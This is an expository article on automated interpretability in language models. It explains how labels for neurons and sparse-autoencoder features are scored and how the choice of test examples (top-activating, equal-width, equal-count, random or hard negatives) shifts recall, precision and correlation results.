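# Scoring feature explanations on top-activating examples or on the full activation distribution

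## How feature explanations are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what makes an internal unit of another neural network fire, then scores the description by how well it predicts the unit's activity. The descriptions are short, such as "legal terms" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers want them because a large network has far more units than people can label by hand, and because labels might help them find things inside a network that are hard to detect from its outputs, such as a hidden bias. A high score does not necessarily mean that anyone understands the unit.

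How strongly a good score supports an explanation depends on which examples were tested. A feature may activate on many thousands of passages, and running a language model on all of them would cost too much, so researchers pick a few. Many explanations are based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and an explanation can fit those perfectly but miss most of what the feature does.

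### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes long lists of numbers. Each place in a list is roughly a neuron, and the number in that place is the neuron's activation on that token. Studying the model one neuron at a time is hard because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations, a mix too varied for any short label to cover.

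One proposed cause is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find these directions, and the directions it learns are its features. For the list of activations *x* that the model produces on one token, the SAE computes

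$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ(x)* is the feature's activation, the amount of that direction present on this token. The SAE learns the weights *wᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* and *b*. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training penalises errors in rebuilding *x* and large total activation, and the second penalty pushes most feature activations to exactly zero.

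In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, including one that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is under one in 100,000, so a typical feature is inactive nearly all the time. The share of tokens on which a feature is active is its density. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature labels, gives a density of 0.033%, or about one token in 3,000, for a feature of the older model GPT-2 that responds to the word "neurons" in writing about the brain.

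A feature's activation distribution is the record of its activations on every token in a large body of text. For the bridge feature, nearly all of these activations will be zero. If it is like most features, the rest will include many small values and a few large ones. Templeton and colleagues report that essentially every example at the top of the distribution refers to the bridge. Lower down, the examples also include other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions.

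Someone who reads only the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly will write "the Golden Gate Bridge", and that label will fit all 20. It is harder to judge whether the label fits the feature as a whole, because the feature also activates weakly on another San Francisco landmark, and that activation could be noise or part of what the feature represents.

### From activations to a label

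Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and later groups have kept its outline. It involves a model whose units need labels (the subject model), a language model that writes the labels (the explainer), and a language model that tests them (the scorer).

The first step is to collect activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their subject models over 10 million tokens, in sequences of 256, and recorded every feature's activations. Even with that much text, some features rarely or never fired. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9b, 30% of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. If a feature has only 200 active tokens, the activating examples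 for both writing and testing its label must come from those 200.

The next step is to choose which passages to show the explainer. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of the same pipeline in 2024, tried the top 10, 20 or 40 passages, a random sample of the top 200, a random sample of all passages that activate the feature, and an even mix of these two random samples.

The explainer gets the chosen passages with some indication of where the unit fired, and it writes a sentence or less. Bills and colleagues gave it a long table with one token and one activation per line. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, found this format unnatural to read and expensive. They instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and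 gave better explanations when the explainer was the weaker model GPT-3.5, though the difference mostly vanished with GPT-4. Their list includes only tokens at or above the 90th percentile of activation, so the explainer doesn't see weak activations even in the passages it gets. Paulo and colleagues mark the active tokens in the running text and list their strengths after each passage, using 40 passages of 32 tokens each.

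In the last step, the researchers test the label by giving it to the scorer with a set of fresh passages, but without the activations. The scorer predicts what the unit does on those passages. The researchers then compare the predictions with the recorded activations, and the label's score measures how closely they agree.

The explainer and the scorer can be given different kinds of examples. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer writes each label from up to 15 of the sequences that activate the feature most strongly, but the test set consists of 50 sequences that activate it at varying strengths and 50 random ones that do not activate it. It would therefore be misleading to call a whole study "top-activating" without saying whether that describes the explainer's examples or the scorer's.

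### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original scoring method. The scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted numbers *s* and the true activations *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The sums run over all tokens *t* in the test, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the true values, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

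An invented example shows what this rewards. Suppose the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge" and the passage is "We drove across the Golden Gate Bridge at dusk". The scorer predicts 3, 6 and 10 for the three words of the name and zero elsewhere, and the true values are 2, 7 and 9. The correlation is 0.99. Now add the passage "We took the ferry to Alcatraz", on which the feature fires weakly, with a 1 on "ferry" and a 2 on "Alcatraz". Going by the label, the scorer predicts zero for every word and misses both activations. The correlation over the two passages together still falls only to 0.97, because large activations dominate the sum.

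Bricken and colleagues use a variant, Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the predicted and true values instead of the values themselves.

In detection, the scorer answers yes or no to whether a whole passage activates the unit. The Alcatraz passage would then count as a miss, with the same weight as a miss on the bridge itself. Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no question on the ground that SAE features are sparse. If a feature is nearly always at zero, most of the variation in its activity lies in whether it fires rather than in how strongly. That seems right as a point about variance, but it also means that weak activations count as much as strong ones.

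Detection also doesn't require the scorer to know where in the passage the unit fires. Fuzzing tests this by marking certain tokens and asking the scorer whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI's version uses seventy passages, seven from each tenth of the activation distribution. Of each seven, five have the active tokens marked and two have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. Neuronpedia's version uses 100 activating passages and 100 non-activating passages, with random tokens marked in the non-activating ones. Its score is the average of the scorer's accuracy on passages where the right answer is yes and its accuracy on those where the right answer is no, so guessing earns about 0.5.

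Fuzzing and detection can score the same label differently, and the difference is informative. Suppose an explainer gave the bridge feature the label "the word 'bridge'". The label would do well in a fuzzing test because it distinguishes a correct mark from one on a random "the". It would do worse in a detection test if the test included passages about other bridges or the card game bridge, because those would cause false positives.

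Simulation costs much more than detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with the open model Llama 70b as the scorer, costs about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Because simulation was so expensive, researchers ran it on only a handful of passages per unit, and with so few it is tempting to make sure that some of them activate the unit strongly.

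Surprisal scoring, another method, measures how much better a language model predicts the activating text when the label comes first. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label lies closer to the activating passages than to the others. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses a kind of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench score as the "average precision" of the predictions, but its formula is the share of sequences that the scorer gets right. The field uses terms loosely, which causes real trouble in one case.

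### Recall, precision and a clash of terms

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it fits plenty of text that doesn't activate the feature, along with everything that does. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" fits only text that activates the feature, but it is too narrow because it leaves out the cases with "won't".

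The recall of an explanation is the share of activating examples that it fits. Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. The broad label has high recall but low precision, and the narrow label has the reverse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the strictest standard, treating a label as the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the text that refers to some concept. A label that met this standard would have perfect precision (the "all") and perfect recall (the "only").

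Many papers use the words "specificity" and "sensitivity" instead, but not always with the same meanings. Anthropic's papers use them to describe how well a *feature* detects a given concept. For Bricken and colleagues, a feature is specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the concept is present. Paulo and colleagues use the words to describe how well a *label* predicts a given feature's activity. For them, a sensitive label catches most activating passages, and a specific label rules out most passages that do not activate the feature. The share of activating passages that fit the concept or label is therefore called "specificity" in Anthropic's papers and "sensitivity" by Paulo and colleagues.

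| Quantity | Name as a property of the explanation | Feature as detector (Anthropic) | Label as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that fit the label | Recall | Specificity | Sensitivity |
| Share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires | Precision | Sensitivity | Precision |
| Share of non-activating inputs that the label rules out | True negative rate | No separate name | Specificity |

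The bottom two rows can look alike, but they differ greatly for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 330 tokens in a million, and its label fits 300 of those and 1% of the tokens on which the feature is silent. Recall is 91%, and the label rules out 99% of the silent tokens. But the remaining 1% is about 10,000 false alarms against 300 hits, so precision is about 3%. In a balanced test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, the same label would produce around 91 hits and a single false alarm, so its low precision would go unnoticed.

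EleutherAI acknowledges that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision, because a random passage is rarely close to the concept. For example, a passage that doesn't contain the word "stop" can't show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. EleutherAI adds that simulation also favors recall, since a scorer could predict activity on every "stop" and still earn a high correlation.

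### How top examples became the standard

Bills and colleagues set out to label all 307,200 neurons in the main processing layers (the MLP layers) of GPT-2 XL, a language model that was already old and small by 2023. According to Lee and colleagues, they ran the model on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, found the five excerpts containing each neuron's highest activations, and gave those to GPT-4 to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives different figures of 50,000 inputs and the top 20. It says that Bills and colleagues used top examples to write explanations because GPT-4 wrote more effective ones from highly activating text than from random text.

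The team's ideal scoring method was to replace a neuron's activations with those simulated from its label, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changed. The score compares this change with the change caused by setting the neuron to its average value. A label scores 1 if the simulated activations disturb the output no more than the true ones would, and 0 if they do no better than the average. Running this test on every neuron took too much compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

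Random text is the natural choice for computing the correlation because it shows how the neuron ordinarily behaves. However, Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons tend to activate rarely, so a small random sample may not represent their behavior.

The problem is worse for SAE features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to these features and scored each one on ten 64-token fragments, or 640 tokens in total. In a purely random sample of that size, a feature with a density of 0.033% would be active on about 0.2 tokens on average. Even if active tokens were scattered independently, roughly four in five samples would contain none, and the correlation would be undefined because every true activation would be zero.

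Bills and colleagues had another reason to report "top-and-random" scores, which mix the strongest excerpts with random ones, alongside scores on random text. If a neuron is polysemantic and fires on, say, four unrelated things, there may be no short explanation of its full behaviour. A low score on random text would then be due to the neuron rather than the method. They still wanted to know whether the method could work on less polysemantic units.

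OpenAI summarized the results fairly carefully. More than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI said meant that the explanations account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI added that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that even a high-scoring one might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. It did not claim that the explanations cover a neuron's full range of activations, but this limit is easy to forget once the score becomes a standard measure and people start comparing numbers.

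Bricken and colleagues objected to the measure within months. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so a mixture of top and random examples mainly tests whether the scorer can distinguish the feature's large activations from zero, and hardly tests the activations in between.

### The sampling rules in use

Five rules for choosing test examples are now in circulation, and some studies combine them.

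The simplest way to score an explanation is to test it only on top-activating examples. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, describes this as typical of studies that pay crowdworkers to judge explanations, where every extra example costs money.

Bills and colleagues popularized top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues call it the standard in the literature and describe it as a way to reduce variance with little computation. Because every test includes some strong activations, the score varies less between small samples, but it is biased toward the top activations. Cunningham and colleagues used five highly activating fragments and five random ones, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same protocol two years later. The "random" fragments in this protocol must show some variation in the feature's activation. This excludes fragments where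 the feature never activates, so the random fragments are not a plain sample of ordinary text.

Equal-width sampling divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal steps and draws the same number of examples from each. Bricken and colleagues used it for their human ratings, with 11 steps, because they thought their earlier work had focused too much on the strongest examples. They warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one reads examples with weaker activations. Their automated test combines a similar sample with other examples. Of its 60 short examples, six come from the top step, two come from each of 12 other steps, and ten are completely random. The remaining twenty directly check for labels that are too broad, using the tokens that activate the feature most strongly but in contexts where it may not fire.

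Equal-count sampling ranks the activating examples, divides them into equal-sized groups (usually ten groups, called deciles) and draws the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues draw ten examples from each decile and add 100 non-activating ones.

Equal-width and equal-count sampling both cover the full range, so a study using either can truthfully report that it sampled "across the whole distribution", but they can produce very different tests. Suppose a feature has 1,000 activating examples, 900 of them below half the maximum activation. Equal-width sampling takes half the test from the upper half of the range, where only 100 of the examples lie. Equal-count sampling takes nine-tenths of the test from the lower half.

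Random-only sampling picks text at random, regardless of how strongly the feature activates on it. Bricken and colleagues consider it the most principled rule. Cunningham and colleagues call it the true test, provided the sample is large. They used it to check their main results and got lower scores, though they expected small samples to understate the labels' quality.

Bricken and colleagues tried drawing examples from every level of activation and weighting the results so that each level counted only as often as it occurs in real text. They gave random examples a weight of 1, and examples from each level a weight equal to the feature's density times the share of its activations at that level. Because densities ranged from one in a thousand to one in a million, almost all the weight went to random text where the feature was inactive. A label could then score well if it led the scorer to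 predict zero almost everywhere, while even a small rate of false positives ruined the score of an otherwise good label.

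## How the choice of examples changes a score

The same label on the same feature can earn very different scores, depending on which examples a researcher tests. To see how large the effect can be, divide the feature's activations into bands from weak to strong. In each band *b*, the label fits some share *m_b* of the activating tokens. If a test takes a share *w_b* of its activating examples from band *b*, the recall it measures is, apart from chance error,

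$$R = \sum_b w_b\, m_b, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

The shares *m_b* are facts about the label and the feature. The weights *w_b* come from the sampling rule, which the researcher chooses.

### One label, several values of recall

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 out of a million tokens, and each test example is a single token. The table splits the range from zero to the maximum activation into four equal bands and gives the weight of each band under four rules.

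| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Active tokens | Share the label fits | Weight: top examples | Weight: equal-width | Weight: by strength | Weight: equal-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 700 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 37.8% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 200 | 60% | 0% | 25% | 32.4% | 20% |
| 50–75% | 75 | 90% | 0% | 25% | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| 75–100% | 25 | 98% | 100% | 25% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| **Recall** | | | **98%** | **68%** | **56%** | **39%** |

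The numbers are invented, but real features can show the same rise. In one feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script made up 25% of the weakest activations and 98% of the strongest.

A researcher who tests only the 20 strongest tokens samples only the top band and reports 98%. Equal-width sampling gives the plain average of the four bands' percentages, 68%. Under equal-count sampling, each decile holds 100 tokens, and the lowest seven deciles all fall in the weakest band. So 70% of test examples come from the band where the label does worst, and recall is 39%. Recall across all 1,000 active tokens is also 39%, since the label fits 387 of them.

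The 56% comes from weighting each token by its activation, using the midpoint of each band (0.125, 0.375 and so on) instead of the exact values. This weighting makes sense if an activation's effect on the network is proportional to its size.

With 100 examples, the 39% has a standard error of about five points. Testing more examples would shrink that error but would not close the 59-point gap between the first rule and the last.

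Two ways of choosing examples can also give the same recall by coincidence. If half of the activating examples come from the top band and half are drawn at random from all 1,000 active tokens, recall is again 68%, although this test weights the middle of the range very differently from the equal-width test.

Another weakness of equal-width sampling is that the bands depend on the single largest activation. Suppose the researcher runs the model on a little more text and finds one token that activates the feature twice as strongly as any before. The four old bands now fit into the lower two new ones, the third is empty, and the fourth holds only the new token. If the three occupied bands count equally, recall is 75% when the label fits that token and 42% when it doesn't, a difference of 33 points due to one token in a million.

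With equal-count sampling, the score is sensitive to the low end of the activation range because it depends on what counts as active. If the researcher drops the weakest half of the lowest band as noise, recall rises from 39% to 46%, assuming the label fits that half as often as the rest of the band.

### Random negatives and rare features

Recall concerns only the tokens on which the feature fires. Precision also depends on *F*, the share of inactive tokens that the label fits, and on the feature's density *d*:

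$$\text{Precision} = \frac{dR}{dR + (1-d)F}$$

Here *R* must be the recall over all active tokens, which is 39% in the example. Suppose the label also fits 0.2% of the 999,000 inactive tokens. That makes 1,998 false alarms and 387 hits, so precision over the whole dataset is about 16%, and predictions that the feature will fire, based on the label, are wrong about five times out of six.

If a label wrongly predicts activation on 0.2% of inactive tokens, about 82% of tests with 100 random negatives will contain no false alarms. A researcher would need roughly 1,500 random negatives for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, the researcher may not be concerned, since correctly ruling out 99.8% of inactive tokens sounds excellent.

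The problem grows as features get rarer. If a feature fires on ten tokens in a million, and *R* and *F* stay the same, precision falls to 0.2%. *F* would have to be about 0.0004% for half of the label's predictions to be right. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also says that this problem with broad labels gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

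The paper measures precision and recall for labels made of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can match against text with little compute. It doesn't measure precision for ordinary English labels, because running GPT-4 over enough text would cost too much. One token-pattern label has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Because these labels can express only simple patterns, their scores are weak evidence of how English labels would score.

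Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran into the base-rate problem when they used labels to predict feature activations in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder, which is like an SAE except that it predicts a layer's output from its input, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on any token. They then asked Llama 3 8B to predict each feature's activation from its label and fed the predictions back into Pythia.

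Even if the predictor correctly ruled out 99% of inactive features, it would still switch on about 320, ten times too many. In practice it ruled out around 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false alarms on every token. With these raw predictions in place, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. Forcing each feature's predictions to follow its true activation distribution removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions, and the result was about as bad as replacing the layer's output with zeros.

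Paulo and Belrose attribute the false alarms mainly to labels that are not specific enough, but some may come from the scorer, which was a fairly small model. The arithmetic can't separate these two causes, because a scorer that misreads a good label produces the same false alarms as one that correctly reads a bad label.

Human raters also produce many false positives when a concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the error rate of crowdworkers at about 13%. At that rate, if a concept appears in 1% of images, a rater will wrongly mark about 15 images for each one they mark correctly.

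### Hard negatives

False alarms are rarely spread evenly over ordinary text. Given the label "the Golden Gate Bridge", a scorer will almost never predict activation on a random sentence about tax law, but it may well do so on a sentence about another suspension bridge. Like recall, *F* is therefore a weighted average, but over kinds of inactive text.

In the running example, suppose that 5,000 of the inactive tokens occur in text close to the concept and that the label wrongly fits 1,800 of them. The other 198 false alarms are scattered over the remaining 994,000 inactive tokens. A random sample of 100 negatives has a 61% chance of containing no tokens from the similar text. A sample of 100 hard negatives, meaning inactive tokens drawn only from the similar text, would contain about 36 false alarms.

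The next table gives the label's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples. Guessing would earn 50%.

| Activating examples | With random negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 99% | 81% |
| Equal-width | 84% | 66% |
| Weighted by strength | 78% | 60% |
| Equal-count | 69% | 51% |

So the label is either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, depending on the test.

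Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of hard negatives on real features. They took 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight language models and tested every label against two sets of negatives: random inactive text, and text where the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction fired. The activating examples, up to 50 per feature, came from all four quarters of the activation distribution.

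The score, AUROC, is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen activating example above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the labels and a Mistral model scoring them, average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with hard negatives. The score dropped for all eight models, both in this setup and when the two language models swapped roles.

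The choice of negatives also changed comparisons between models. With random negatives, the labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.833 and those for GPT-2 scored 0.753. With hard negatives, they scored 0.675 and 0.677. A researcher using only random negatives would have concluded that the larger model's features were easier to explain, but at least part of that advantage seems to have come from easy negatives.

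One way to find hard negatives is to use text that activates features with directions similar to that of the feature under test. EleutherAI also tried this, but left the results in an appendix because its method did not properly account for features that fire together. Text that activates a neighbouring feature may also activate the feature under test, in which case it isn't a negative.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing the target feature with the features whose activations overlap most with its own. A judge sees pairs of passages, one for the target feature and one for a similar feature, and the label's score is the share of pairs in which it fits the target's passage better. This penalises labels that many features share, such as "plural nouns", which 101 features have in one existing set of annotations. That label might fit all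 of them reasonably well, but nobody could use it to identify which one is firing.

Hard negatives also bias the score, because they make up all of the negatives in the harder test but only 0.5% of the inactive tokens in the invented example. A user who applied the label to ordinary text would see far fewer errors per token than the 36% in that test. Paulo and colleagues use randomly chosen non-activating text in their scoring methods, and they say that the selection of non-activating examples still needs work.

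Negatives can also be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to meaning. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small. By Chen's reconstruction, the non-activating passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the activating ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the negatives, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanations. The language models that did the original scoring reached 0.838.

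When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the one original scorer available for a rerun, changed by only 0.001. The flaw in the marking therefore doesn't seem to have inflated Llama's scores, though a scorer trained on such data might learn to exploit it.

### Correlation on a top-and-random sample

Simulation scores combine activating and inactive tokens in a single correlation, so the weights are harder to see. Suppose a test consists of five top-activating passages and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand, the 320 random tokens will contain about 0.3 activations on average. They have only about an 8% chance of including an activation from either of the two middle bands. The test therefore consists of strong activations, zeros, and any weaker activations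 around the peaks in the top passages.

Some researchers require each random passage to contain some activity. This adds weak activations to the test, but they hardly affect the score. Correlation depends on squared distances from the average, which is close to zero for a rare feature, so an activation of 0.875 contributes about 49 times as much as one of 0.125.

Suppose five of the 640 tokens have an activation of 0.875, five have an activation of 0.125, and the rest have zero. A scorer that predicts the five strong activations exactly and zero everywhere else misses half of the active tokens, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.99 with the true activations.

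A false alarm lowers the correlation much more. If the same scorer also predicts 0.875 on one inactive token, the correlation drops to 0.90. A label that is too broad can therefore lower the correlation, but only if the sample includes text where the label causes a false alarm. If most false alarms come from text close to the concept, five random passages will seldom include one.

Chen gives a formula for how much of a correlation comes from telling passages apart. Split every activation into the average of its passage and the token's distance from that average. Then

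$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here *r_b* is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, and *r_w* is the correlation between the true and predicted deviations from those averages. *η²* is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and *η̂²* is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer gives every token in a passage the same number, *η̂* equals 1 and the second term disappears, so its score cannot exceed *η*.

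On the top-and-random passages that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL, *η* averaged 0.288 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels had an average correlation of 0.160. Someone who knew only each passage's average activation, and not which tokens mattered, would therefore have scored well above GPT-4. Even a cruder rule, which predicted 1 throughout the five top passages and 0 in the others, scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

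Comparing either rule with GPT-4 is unfair, since GPT-4 did not know which passages were the top ones. Chen also notes that a label can deserve credit for separating passages, because a label that correctly names the contexts in the top passages will separate them from the others. Still, the result shows that a correlation of about 0.2 on this kind of test can be reached without using any information about individual tokens. Reporting *r_w* next to the overall score would show whether the scorer can also find the right tokens within a passage.

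### Restoring the natural proportions

Sampling and weighting are separate choices. A researcher can draw 25 examples from each band to test every level of activation properly, then weight the four results by 70%, 20%, 7.5% and 2.5% to recover the recall of 39%. It seems natural to do the same for the inactive tokens to get a score for the whole dataset.

The importance scoring of Bricken and colleagues is a version of this idea. Each random example has a weight of 1, and each example from an activation band has a weight equal to the feature's density times that band's share of the feature's activations. For the invented feature, that is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 in the weakest band and 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.000025 in the strongest. One random example therefore counts as much as 40,000 examples from the strongest band. If a test has 25 examples from each band and 100 random ones, the examples from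 the bands together make up about 0.025% of the total weight.

At these proportions, a useless label can be more accurate than an informative one. The label "never fires" is right on 99.9% of the million tokens, while the original label is right on 99.7%, with errors on 613 active tokens and 1,998 inactive ones. Bricken and colleagues used rank correlation rather than accuracy and gave a score of zero when the scorer predicted the same value everywhere. "Never fires" would therefore have scored zero, but a label that led the scorer to predict almost no activity could still score well.

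Correlation also drops sharply when a label over-predicts slightly. If the label and the feature are both treated as yes-or-no variables, their correlation over the million tokens would be 0.62 with no false alarms, but it is 0.25 with false alarms on 0.2% of the inactive tokens.

When Bricken and colleagues applied the weights to real features, many scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They suspect the difference arises because neurons fire more often. On the random examples, an average of 88% of a feature's true activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's, so random text contained more neuron activity to predict. The weighting also nearly removed their check for broad labels, because the examples with top tokens in other contexts got the same tiny weight as the top band.

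The weights correctly describe ordinary text. In the invented example, five out of six predicted activations are false alarms, which matters to anyone using the label to find the feature's activations in new text. The low score is much less helpful to someone who wants to know what the feature responds to, because it mostly reflects tokens on which the feature is inactive.

Oikarinen and colleagues think explanations should be scored on the whole dataset, at least for neurons in image models. But having three people check every image for one label would cost about $600, and a small random sample may contain no image of the concept. They therefore choose images with probability *q*, which is higher when the neuron is strongly active and an image model that takes little compute detects the concept. They multiply each result by *p/q*, where *p* is the probability of choosing that image in a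 plain random draw. This cancels the bias from uneven sampling, and they needed about one-thirtieth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

The two groups use the same principle for different purposes. Importance sampling reduces the compute needed to estimate a full-dataset score, but it can't resolve Bricken and colleagues' objection that such a score mostly measures predictions of zero when the feature is very sparse.

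### What each weighting measures

Each way of weighting the examples measures something different, so none is neutral. Testing only top examples shows whether a label describes the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. That may be enough for someone who plans to act only on very strong activations, but it doesn't test the label on the rest of the range. Adding random passages and computing a correlation measures whether the label helps a scorer tell those high values from zero.

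Equal-width sampling measures how accurate the label stays as activation falls, and it counts rare strong activations as much as common weak ones. Equal-count sampling measures how often the label is right when the feature is on. Weighting by activation strength measures how much of the feature's total activation the label accounts for. Random negatives test whether the label separates the feature from unrelated text, and hard negatives test whether it separates the feature from its closest neighbours. Importance weighting measures how well the label predicts the feature's behaviour over ordinary text, where the feature is nearly always inactive.

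Testing on ordinary text still requires choosing a dataset. When Paulo and colleagues switched from web text to the Pile, which is closer to their Gemma SAE's training data, the share of features that rarely or never fired fell from 30% to 15%. Changing only the dataset can change a feature's density, and with it the precision of its label.

A study can let readers choose the weights by publishing the recall in each activation band, the number of tokens in each band, and separate false-alarm rates for random and hard negatives. They can then calculate the score that suits their purpose.

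## What researchers see when they read weak and middling activations

How much the sampling rule changes a score depends on how fast a label's fit declines as activation falls. To measure that decline in a real unit, a person or a language model has to read examples from every level of activation. The groups that did this found that labels fit strong activations well and weak ones much less well. Researchers agree less about why this happens and whether it matters.

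### One neuron in four collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about top examples. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers took the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer that represent the whole sentence and treated each number as one neuron's activation. They then read the ten sentences on which a neuron was most active.

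Neuron 221 of the same BERT model had different top-activating sentences in three text collections. In the Quora questions, the neuron looked easy to label because the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora collection would have labeled the neuron "questions about song meanings", and every top example would have supported that label.

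To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team annotated the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in BERT's activity, and 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Without knowing which sets were randomly drawn, the annotators looked for any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as topic or length. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

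The most troubling result is that the top examples for random directions were as easy to read as those for neurons, even though there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. At least in BERT, then, a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a unit represents anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. A simple classifier could use BERT's activations to identify which of the four datasets a sentence came from with high accuracy. Each dataset therefore occupies its own region, and the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different place for each one. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so a dataset's top ten sentences often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Some patterns may also have come from the annotators, since one found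 an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

The top examples in one collection can be middling examples in another. When the researchers compared pairs of collections, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. Pooling those two collections would push the weaker list out of the top ten. Its pattern would still appear lower in the distribution, but someone reading only the top examples would miss it.

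The team also divided each neuron's full set of activations into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the token's frequency across all five fifths, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. On the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as neuron 275 became more active. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. So some of these directions have a consistent meaning, although the top ten sentences may not reveal it.

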